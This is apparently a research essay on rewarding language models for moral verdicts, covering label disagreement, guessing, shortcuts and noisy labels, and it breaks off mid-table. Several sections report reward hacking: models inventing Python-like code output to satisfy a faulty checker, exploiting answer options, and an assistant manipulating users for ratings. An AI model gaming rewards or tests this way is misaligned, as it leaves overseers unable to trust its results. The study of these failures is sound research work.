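One reply is that an adviser doesn't need moral worth, or perhaps even understanding, as long as its advice is right. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it. Jones argues that he should sometimes take women's word that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that understanding has a value that mere knowledge lacks, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on trustworthy moral testimony.

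Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, applies this kind of standard to language models. He assumes they have no moral understanding and asks whether their behavior reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. He also accepts explanations that a model constructs after reaching its decision, provided they make sense and appeal to acceptable norms. But his standard requires a model to respond to morally relevant factors, accept correction and give people satisfactory explanations. A model could match every label in its training set and meet none of these requirements.

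The reply also assumes reliability, but the original worry was how to get it. Peter can check the women's record over many cases. A developer can similarly test a model on cases outside its training set, and if those cases are varied enough, a good score is evidence of reliability. But if they all resemble Ana's, Ben's and Carla's, the harm rule and the release rule will both get perfect scores, and the developer will learn nothing about what the model would tell Dev.

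Users may not notice the difference by reading the model's reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that a language model's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

People seem to care about reasons when they choose an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. Each participant also answered a questionnaire about values. One adviser matched only the decision those values favored, another matched the values but recommended the opposite decision, and the third matched both. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that matched their values but not the decision (40% of choices). When they considered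 using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted toward the one that matched both. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. However, the study measured whether reasons matched a person's values, and someone with poor values might prefer an adviser with equally poor reasons.

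## The case that many ethical questions have no single verdict to reward

Rewarding a model for matching a label makes sense only if the label is the right answer. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so except in extreme cases, nobody can supply a definitive answer to measure a model against. They take the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called this condition reasonable pluralism.

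They were writing about how researchers test models, not how developers train them. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral abilities. All but one elicited verdicts from models, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 checked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of the reference answer, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None of the 69 tested whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

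The objection also applies to training, because rewarding a model's answers means testing it repeatedly. If a fair-minded person could either condemn Dana's silence or forgive it, labeling her silence "wrong" penalizes a model that reasons well and forgives her. Rewarding every reasonable verdict would not help, because both verdicts would then earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the question. To separate good answers from bad ones, the reward has to depend on something other than the verdict.

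Snoswell and colleagues suggest holding models to the standard that people in a pluralistic society apply to one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Other people can cooperate with such an agent because they can predict how it will respond to moral reasons. The paper recommends collecting examples of good reasoning under several moral theories, training a model to recognize it, and using that model in reinforcement learning.

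However, Snoswell and colleagues do not estimate how many moral questions are open to reasonable disagreement. How strongly their argument counts against verdict-only reward depends on which questions developers use and how they get the labels.

### Where the labels come from

ETHICS, a widely used dataset of more than 130,000 examples, has labels only for clear cases. To build it, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020) had crowd workers write most of the scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and discarded those with low agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The labels are also based on ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

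Other researchers use AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Commenters reply with a code meaning that the poster is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information to judge. *Morality in The Mundane* (2022) reports that the top-voted comment's verdict becomes the post's verdict. To sort comments into two classes, the paper keeps only the first two codes. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts "everyone" as a verdict against the poster and "no one" as one in the poster's favor.

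This choice can reverse a majority label. Suppose 35 commenters blame only Dana, 25 blame both her and her manager, and 40 blame only the manager. If a researcher discards the 25, the majority clears Dana by 40 to 35, but if the researcher counts them against her, the majority condemns her by 60 to 40. Snoswell and colleagues point out more generally that different ways of combining judgments give different results, and that nobody has a way to choose among them.

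Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, separated clear moral cases from unclear ones in a survey called MoralChoice. Each of its 687 low-ambiguity cases pairs an acceptable action with one that breaks a moral rule. In one case, the choice is between stopping for a pedestrian and accelerating into them. An AI model drafted these cases, three annotators judged each one, and the researchers used a majority vote to remove any that seemed ambiguous. In the 680 high-ambiguity cases, both actions are open to objection. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The high-ambiguity cases have no preferred answer, so a developer who wanted to reward only verdicts on them would have to invent one.

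### How much people disagree

People disagree somewhat even about cases that researchers have filtered for agreement. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, picked 500 ETHICS items that seemed to depend on moral considerations and had three people relabel each one. Pairs of annotators agreed on the verdict 88.1% of the time. Since only one of the three pairs agrees when annotators split two to one, this implies that about 18% of the items did not get a unanimous verdict.

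The annotators also gave different reasons. When they called an everyday action wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The overlap between two annotators' choices (the number of principles both chose, divided by the number either chose) averaged 0.42 for these cases and 0.27 for cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. These figures are not directly comparable with the 88.1%, because annotators who guessed would agree far more often when choosing between two verdicts than among ten principles. Still, they suggest that grading reasons instead of verdicts would not avoid disagreement.

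On the forum AmITheAsshole, opinion ranges from near-consensus to an even split. Chen and colleagues gathered 54,827 verdicts on 135 posts, but they deliberately included many controversial ones, so their data do not show how common disputes are. In an experiment, they asked 2,159 people to judge two posts each and then judge them again. People in a control group, who learned nothing about others' views, changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of judgments. People who saw how the forum had split, but saw no arguments, did so in 15.9%. So a label may depend partly on whether the labelers can see one another's answers.

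### How easily models' verdicts shift

Models' verdicts are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on 2,939 posts from the same forum, changing how the story was told or how the question was put while keeping the conflict the same:

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
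| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions, so that the model offers free-form advice | 55.0% |

The models' verdicts changed about 8% of the time even when nothing else did, so the trivial edits had no clear effect, but the other changes did. When the researchers changed the story, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault.

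The 55% figure is less certain than the others because another model had to infer a verdict from the advice. But the models blamed the poster far less often when they gave free-form advice (9% of cases) than when they were asked for a verdict first (38%). Verdict-only reward needs a fixed format so that a rule can find the verdict. A model trained in that format might give different verdicts to users who just describe a problem. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

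A model's instability doesn't prove that a question has no right answer, since a model could be just as erratic about arithmetic. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, treat instability and disagreement as separate problems in their 2026 *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at one author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

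To test for competence, the roadmap proposes new questions that models cannot have memorized, asked in several wordings and formats. Testers would change some details that matter and others that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap offers no such test for pluralism. It suggests that a global effort may be needed to develop evaluations for particular cultures, but that would still leave disagreements within each culture.

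### Scoring the reasoning instead

*MoReBench* grades models' reasoning on cases with more than one defensible conclusion. Each case is a dilemma with two possible actions. In some, the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has cooked an unappealing meal. In others, the model must decide what to do itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

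The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria in all. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, sets them out clearly, explains how they bear on one another, helps with the decision and avoids harmful or illegal advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Another AI model decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is

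100 × (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

with minus signs ignored. A miniature rubric for Dana might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful, "wrong" | Careful, "not wrong" | Careless, "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the fever as a reason to miss the shift | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judges her silence separately from her absence | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
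| Considers how the silence affected her colleagues | +2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests what she could do now | +1 | No | No | No |
| Accuses her of something the case does not support | −2 | No | No | Yes |
| Rubric score | | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| Verdict-only reward if the label is "wrong" | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To check that the real rubrics did not favor one side, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias. The grading model is a bigger concern. In the category where it did worst, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed and wrongly credited criteria) was about 76% against human experts' marks, so many of its individual marks were probably wrong.

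Across 14 models from 2025, chains of thought met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about how considerations bear on one another. Scores were almost uncorrelated with results on mathematics or coding tests, which is some reason to doubt that training methods from those fields will work equally well in ethics. When asked to reason within a particular theory, the models did better with Kantian ethics (66%) and utilitarianism (65%) than with virtue ethics (58%).

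Zhu and Lazar dispute the low scores. After they rewrote the criteria they considered too specific, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, then scored 89.0, within three points of the best. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organize moral considerations well. Alternatively, the looser criteria may no longer separate good reasoning from mediocre, which would make them less useful as a reward.

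### Keeping the verdicts but avoiding the disputes

Defenders of verdict-only reward can reply that many moral questions have answers that nearly everyone accepts. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues found 93.9% agreement when they checked their labels with annotators in India. The reply holds for cases such as the driver and the pedestrian. But agreement in these datasets is high partly because researchers removed the cases that people disagreed about. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since most of Huckleberry Finn's neighbors would have agreed that helping Jim escape was theft.

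Training only on cases that people agree about may teach models little, because they already get most of these right. In the 2023 MoralChoice survey, most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in low-ambiguity cases. When every answer in a GRPO group matches the label, the model learns nothing from that group.

Such cases may also fail to teach what hard ones require. In a low-ambiguity MoralChoice case, a model can find the preferred action by noticing that the other one breaks a rule. That doesn't settle what to do about the dying mother, where the model has to weigh one objection against another. Developers could choose better easy cases, such as the four versions of Dana's story. Most people would probably agree on all four, yet no crude rule matches all four labels. But even these cases mainly teach which considerations count. They set only rough limits on how much each one weighs,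 and the hard cases fall within those limits.

The evidence on whether skill with easy cases carries over to hard ones is indirect and mostly discouraging. Kilov and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones. Scherrer and colleagues found that GPT-4 and several other models clearly favored one action in most high-ambiguity cases, by about 80% to 20% on average. They suspect, but did not test, that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that spread to ambiguous cases. If so, learning from clear cases leads models to take sides in hard ones.

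A third reply is that a label can record the distribution of views. *Scruples* (2020) does this for 32,766 real-life anecdotes, using 626,714 judgments to estimate how likely a member of the community is to hold each opinion. The estimates are rough because the median anecdote has only eight judgments. If a community is evenly divided, eight members chosen at random will split at least as unevenly as six to two 29% of the time.

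Turning the distribution into a reward is difficult. If 60% of labelers call Dana's silence wrong, and each answer earns the share of labelers who agree with it, "wrong" earns 0.6 and "not wrong" earns 0.4. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it turns these into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, as it did with An and Du's scores. A 51–49 split therefore trains the model toward the majority verdict as strongly as a 99–1 split. Without that division, a close split has a weaker effect, but it still trains the model toward the majority verdict.

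A developer could instead have the model estimate the share of people who would say "wrong", and reward it with 1 − (estimate − actual share)². The model would then do best by reporting disagreement accurately. But it would be learning to predict opinion, which Kilov and colleagues distinguish from moral competence. It could also estimate 60% while still claiming in its chain of thought that Dana "didn't feel like going in".

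## How much reward goes to guesses and shortcuts on yes-or-no questions

Even when nearly everyone accepts the same verdict on a moral question, some of the reward for matching it goes to answers reached by luck or by a shortcut. We can calculate how much with simple algebra.

Suppose that a share s of a model's answers to a question contain sound reasoning. Those answers match the label with probability a, and answers with unsound reasoning match it with probability g. The share of rewarded answers that contain sound reasoning is then

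sa / (sa + (1 − s)g)

Suppose 30% of answers come from sound reasoning (s = 0.3), which is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9). If unsound reasoning is right half the time on a yes-or-no question (g = 0.5), only about 44% of the rewarded answers come from sound reasoning. If the answer were a number instead, and unsound reasoning were right 2% of the time (g = 0.02), about 95% would.

### Guessing slows learning but does not reverse it

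On the yes-or-no question, unsound answers make up 70% of the total but receive only 56% of the rewards. So rewarding more unsound answers than sound ones doesn't make unsound reasoning more common.

To see how strongly training favors sound reasoning, imagine that a single adjustable number z controls how often the model reasons soundly, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the simplest version of this kind of training, each rewarded answer moves z in the direction that makes such answers more likely, and unrewarded answers leave it alone. A rewarded sound answer moves z up by 1 − s, and a rewarded unsound answer moves it down by s. The average push on z is therefore

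sa(1 − s) − (1 − s)gs = s(1 − s)(a − g)

This comes to 0.084 for the yes-or-no question and 0.185 for the open one. Both are positive, so training on either kind of question makes sound reasoning more common. If a and g never changed, the yes-or-no question would need 2.2 times as many steps as the open one to produce the same improvement. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the ratio to about 2.4 at the start of training.

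Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar formula for GRPO when the program that checks answers makes mistakes. They found that the direction of learning depends on J, the chance that the checker accepts a good answer minus the chance that it accepts a bad one. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. They saw the same pattern when they used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a model to write Python programs.

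Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a wrong acceptance. Matching the label is then an imperfect test of the reasoning, with J equal to a − g. They also report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, wrongly accepting bad programs did more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones, even when J was the same. With J at 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0% when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8% for an accurate checker. Lucky guesses are wrong acceptances, so they may do somewhat more harm than the formula implies.

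*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* predicts that the gap between a and g will widen during training, because correct reasoning will lead to the right answer more often and incorrect reasoning less often. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for this, since a model that guesses will still be right half the time.

### How little each reward reveals

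A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip, however long the chain of thought. Only part of that information is about whether the reasoning was sound. With the numbers above, that part is about 0.62 bits for the open question but only about 0.12 bits for the yes-or-no question.

If each answer matches the label with probability p, the chance that a GRPO group of n answers is wasted because all its rewards are equal is

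p^n + (1 − p)^n

In a group of eight, that is about 2% when p is 0.62, but 66% when p is 0.95.

If a model never reasoned soundly, all eight of its answers to the open question would be wrong 85% of the time, and training would then not change the model. On the yes-or-no question, some of its guesses would be rewarded and others not more than 99% of the time, so training would almost always change the model.

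### When a shortcut matches more labels than sound reasoning

A shortcut can do something that guessing cannot, which is to match labels more often than sound reasoning does. Call its chance of matching c. With more than two styles of reasoning, the push on each style is

share of answers × (its chance of matching − the average chance of matching)

For two styles, this reduces to the earlier formula. Now suppose again that sound reasoning matches 90% of labels, a shortcut 95% and guesses 50%:

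| Style | Share early on | Push | Share later | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 30% | +0.07 | 70% | −0.007 |
| Shortcut | 10% | +0.03 | 29% | +0.011 |
| Guessing | 60% | −0.10 | 1% | −0.004 |

The later pushes, which favor the shortcut, are much weaker than the early ones, so a developer who stopped in time could keep most of the benefit. But the average reward rises from about 67% to 91% between the two stages and would keep rising, so the developer would have to examine the model's reasoning to know when to stop.

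If the shortcut and sound reasoning match the rewarded verdict equally often, the reward can't distinguish them. In Rad and colleagues' simplified version of GRPO, when several styles earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Whether the model ends up reasoning soundly would then depend on which of the two it used more often before training.

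Shortcuts can work well on simple moral questions. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on ETHICS, a program that ignored word order got 63% of the commonsense questions right. BERT-base, a small language model, got 86.5%, but only 48.7% on a second set that the researchers had filtered to remove misleading cues. The filter keeps questions that such models find hard, so some of this drop was inevitable. These models date from 2020 or earlier, and a current model would score higher and have more ways to find shortcuts.

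### Random and biased label errors

Suppose that a share e of the labels are wrong at random. Sound reasoning then matches with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. The same change applies to g, so the difference between them shrinks to

(a − g)(1 − 2e)

With 10% of labels wrong, the push of 0.084 falls to 0.067. With 25% wrong it halves, and with 50% wrong it vanishes. The same error rate, e, weakens the push less on an open question, where the push is multiplied by about 1 − e. Right answers still go unrewarded when the label is wrong, but wrong answers rarely earn reward, because they would have to contain the same wrong number as the label.

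Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, showed how much the answer format can matter when labels are unreliable. They trained a model on competition mathematics problems, using the most common answer among its own attempts as the label. When the model wrote its own answers, its accuracy rose steadily. When it chose among four options on the same problems, its accuracy rose and then collapsed, because different mistakes led to the same wrong option, which became the label and was rewarded. Human labelers would probably share fewer of the model's mistakes, but a developer who uses another model to label answers could have a similar problem.

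Experiments in mathematics suggest that training can work despite a lot of random error. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors. It learned nothing at 50%, as the formula predicts, but the formula does not predict the collapse of a different model at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, performance held up until more than 30% of the labels were wrong.

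*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its researchers rechecked the labels they had deliberately made wrong and, according to Gupta and Joshi, found that 16.4% were correct. Experiments without such a check may therefore overstate how much error a model can tolerate. The paper also argues that errors in real datasets are often systematic.

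Systematic errors, such as the prejudice against mothers mentioned earlier, are worse because a model can learn them. Suppose that one case in ten is about a mother who had a good excuse for missing work. Labelers wrongly condemn 80% of these mothers and get everything else right, so 8% of all labels are wrong. Compare perfect reasoning with reasoning that is perfect except that it always condemns these mothers:

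| | Labels matched by perfect reasoning | Labels matched by prejudiced reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% of labels wrong at random | 92% | 84% |
| 8% wrong, all about mothers | 92% | 98% |

Among the cases about mothers, e is 0.8 and 1 − 2e is −0.6, so training pushes the model away from sound reasoning in those cases.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors by training models on arithmetic with a faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, so the error only slowed their learning. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", they learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. Their accuracy fell almost to zero, although few answers contained the word when training began. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly"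 instead, the models mostly kept reasoning correctly after the word, but stopped improving too early.

On a yes-or-no question, a biased label rejects the right verdict and rewards the wrong one. But a model can exploit a bias about mothers only in cases that involve them, whereas it can add "python" to any answer. Gupta and Joshi found that errors tied to particular questions gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage. Biased labels would therefore probably damage the model's reasoning about mothers, and perhaps about similar cases, without destroying the rest.

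### Removing or rewriting questions

Some developers avoid easily guessed questions. *Kimi k1.5* excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof-based questions. It also had a model guess the answers to other general questions without any chain of thought, and removed each question that the model got right within eight attempts. If a model flipped a coin on yes-or-no moral questions, this test would remove all but about one in 256. The remaining questions would mostly be ones on which the model's first impression was consistently wrong, and those might be worth keeping.

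Others rewrite the questions. *FEVO* (2025), a project to train models in finance, turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, sometimes making several from one original by using its different options. This isn't always possible. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to judge which of two responses is better. They note that the comparison is essential to the task, even though it lets a model guess the right choice while giving flawed criticisms.

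A moral question is easier to make open-ended. Instead of asking whether Dana acted wrongly, a developer could ask what, if anything, she should apologize for. Few careless guesses would happen to match "not telling anyone". But a fixed rule could no longer check the answer, because "leaving her colleagues in the dark" would be just as good. A person or a model would have to compare meanings. The answer would also contain part of the reasoning, so rewarding it would be a step toward rewarding reasons.

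Rewriting questions also has mixed results. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two models on medical questions. Compared with training on the originals, three ways of converting the questions to open ones raised one model's average score by 1.0 to 1.5 points but did not help the other. Keeping the multiple-choice format and writing more tempting wrong options raised the two models' scores by 2.5 and 1.7 points. Most of the tests were also multiple-choice, which may have favored that method.

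### Making the wrong answer tempting

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that g doesn't have to be 0.5 on a two-way question. They treat unsound reasoning as a mixture of random guessing, with weight λ, and a systematic preference for the right option, with strength q. With n options,

g = (1 − λ)q + λ/n

Suppose λ is 0.4 and n is 2. If the wrong option is obviously wrong, q might be 0.8, so g is 0.68 and the push is only 0.046. If it is tempting, q might be 0.3, so g falls to 0.38 and the push rises to 0.109.

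To test this, they cut ten-option questions down to two options and trained models on them. Models trained with the least tempting wrong option scored 49.4% and 39.9% on ten-option test questions, while those trained with the most tempting one scored 53.2% and 47.0%. Training on the easier questions also led to shorter answers and to more groups in which every answer was right. Two-option questions can therefore be useful for training, though a randomly chosen wrong option did almost as well as the most tempting one.

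Harder options only partly solve the problem, according to Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions to see how much the models gained from seeing the options. If a model can answer 60% of questions without options and guesses the rest, it should get 80% when it has two options. Anything beyond that is exploitation of the options. The larger models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, more than guessing could explain. Most models beat chance when they saw only the options, without the question. Replacing the options with harder and more numerous ones usually reduced this effect but did not eliminate it, and models trained to reason were especially good at exploiting what remained. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, adds that the wrong option a model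 picks often misrepresents its mistake.

Raman and colleagues studied testing, not training, and their findings apply more to some ethical questions than others. The options "wrong" and "not wrong" are the same for every question, so they contain no clues. But when a dilemma comes with two written actions, such as stopping for a pedestrian and accelerating into them, a model can choose well without reading the rest. They recommend having models reason before they see the options, and a developer could do the same with moral dilemmas in training. For plain yes-or-no questions, any shortcut must be in the description of the case, so developers need to change the description.

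### Pairs of cases

One way to do this is to write cases in pairs that differ in one morally relevant fact and have opposite labels. The four versions of Dana's story include two such pairs, one that varies the phone call and one that varies her reason for staying home. Any rule that ignores the differing fact gives both cases the same verdict, so it matches exactly one of the two labels. A shortcut of this kind that matched 95% of ordinary labels would match only 50% of the labels on these pairs, the same as a coin flip would on average.

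ETHICS already contains groups like this. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes one in which someone expects their partner to take them to dinner. This is reasonable on their anniversary but not if they have cheated on the partner. Each group in this part of the dataset has four versions, two reasonable and two not, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model credit only if it got all four right. A model that guesses at random on each version then gets credit 6.3% of the time instead of 50%.

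They used this rule for testing, but it could also serve as a reward. Suppose a model judges all four versions in one answer, reasons soundly about all of them or none, and has an independent chance of matching each label. With the original numbers, sound reasoning earns the reward 66% of the time (0.9^4) and guessing 6%. The share of rewarded answers that are soundly reasoned rises from 44% to 82%. However, the push is 0.125 for all four verdicts together, while rewarding them separately gives a push of 0.084 for each. Scoring the group as a whole therefore gives more accurate rewards, but fewer of them. Most of the protection against shortcuts comes simply from including the pairs in the training set.

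If every group of four questions had two yes labels and two no labels, a model could learn that pattern and guess all four correctly one time in six. Developers therefore need some pairs in which an irrelevant detail changes and the verdict stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* produced such edits automatically by prompting a model to change exactly one irrelevant detail, such as the weather, and leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone.

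Pairs of similar cases can expose reasoning that ignores a morally important difference. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's moral ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. People approved of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves (an average rating of 2.56), but not of someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children (−0.32). The model approved of both, with ratings of 3.70 and 3.81.

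Writing the pairs takes moral judgment. For *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), three authors independently judged whether each of 200 small edits to ETHICS cases reversed the verdict. They agreed on every edit meant to preserve the verdict but split over seven meant to reverse it. One of the seven replaced the snail in "I crushed a snail with my foot" with a mosquito. If a developer labeled that pair "wrong" and "not wrong", the model would learn from the reward that the difference between a snail and a mosquito matters, but not why.

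## What experiments in mathematics found about rewarding answers or steps

In mathematics, researchers can measure how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, while in ethics they can only guess. They can also train one model by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and another by rewarding correct steps, then compare the models' reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison in 2022. They used grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. For process supervision, they trained a model to imitate human-written solutions. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones with the right final answer, and repeated this. At test time, each model tried every problem 96 times, and its most common answer was the one graded. Annotators then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions from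 each model that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

So the answers were about equally good, but the answer-trained model made more mistakes in its reasoning. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if mistakes counted only when both annotators saw them, and 31.7% if they counted when either did. Some of the mistakes were fairly harmless. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

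Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions written by another model. One was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right, yet its scores for individual steps matched annotators' marks 85% of the time and the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a good step was easier to learn than working out the answer. When they used this model's scores instead of final answers to choose training solutions, the share of right answers reached through faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

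This result is some of the best evidence that training on answers alone can teach a model to take steps into account. But it depends on the answers being hard to work out. A reward model that already favors one verdict in Dana's case could predict whether a chain of thought matches the label by reading only the verdict.

Uesato and colleagues expected rewards for answers to encourage sound reasoning more strongly in mathematics than in other fields, because a mistake in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong. In other fields, bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

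### Steps pull ahead on harder problems

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, competition problems and far more feedback (800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions). They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions and counted how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. They did not retrain the model that wrote the solutions.

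The reward model trained on steps picked the correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems. The one trained on answers did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model scored 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer scored 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. They used their large step-trained model in place of human labelers and marked the same solutions in three ways, by marking each step up to the first mistake, by giving the whole solution one mark, and by checking the final answer. Marking steps worked best at every amount of data they tried, from one solution per problem to 200. They think this also explains the earlier result, since a little feedback on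 steps does about as well as a lot of feedback on outcomes.

Their explanation for the advantage is that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so hearing that an attempt failed reveals little. (The theorem by Jia and colleagues implies that this handicap can be small, but only when the data cover enough cases.)

The other two kinds of marking matter more for ethics. Both gave one mark per solution, but marking the whole solution worked noticeably better than checking only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. If such solutions noticeably harm training on competition problems, they should harm it more on questions with two possible answers.

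Still, these experiments measured only whether answers were right. They show that feedback on steps helps a reward model find right answers, but they do not show whether a model trained using that reward model would reason better.

### Does rewarding answers make correct reasoning more common?

Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that it does in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the source of the theorem about GRPO described earlier. They were responding to a puzzling result on Pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of a model's K attempts has the right answer. Training on final answers improves a model's first attempt, but when K is large, the untrained model often matches or beats the trained one. Some researchers concluded that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

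Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's right answers are lucky. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), which also examined competition problems, likewise found that lucky guesses can greatly inflate Pass@K. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought are both correct. If D of a model's G attempts meet this standard,

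CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts have the right answer, but only one of those four has a correct chain of reasoning. Then Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed and got 8 of 16 right would have a Pass@4 of 96%.

They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers. On two years of the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems and disappeared on a set with many physics questions.

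They also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of right answers with correct chains rose from the first few training steps, as their theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. With so few wrong answers left, GRPO provided little training signal on those questions, so the flaws could persist.

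All of this depends on someone judging the chains. Wen and colleagues used a small language model, had it judge each chain several times, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that judge and two larger ones on 720 correct solutions, which they edited in various ways. The judges accepted these shares:

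| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
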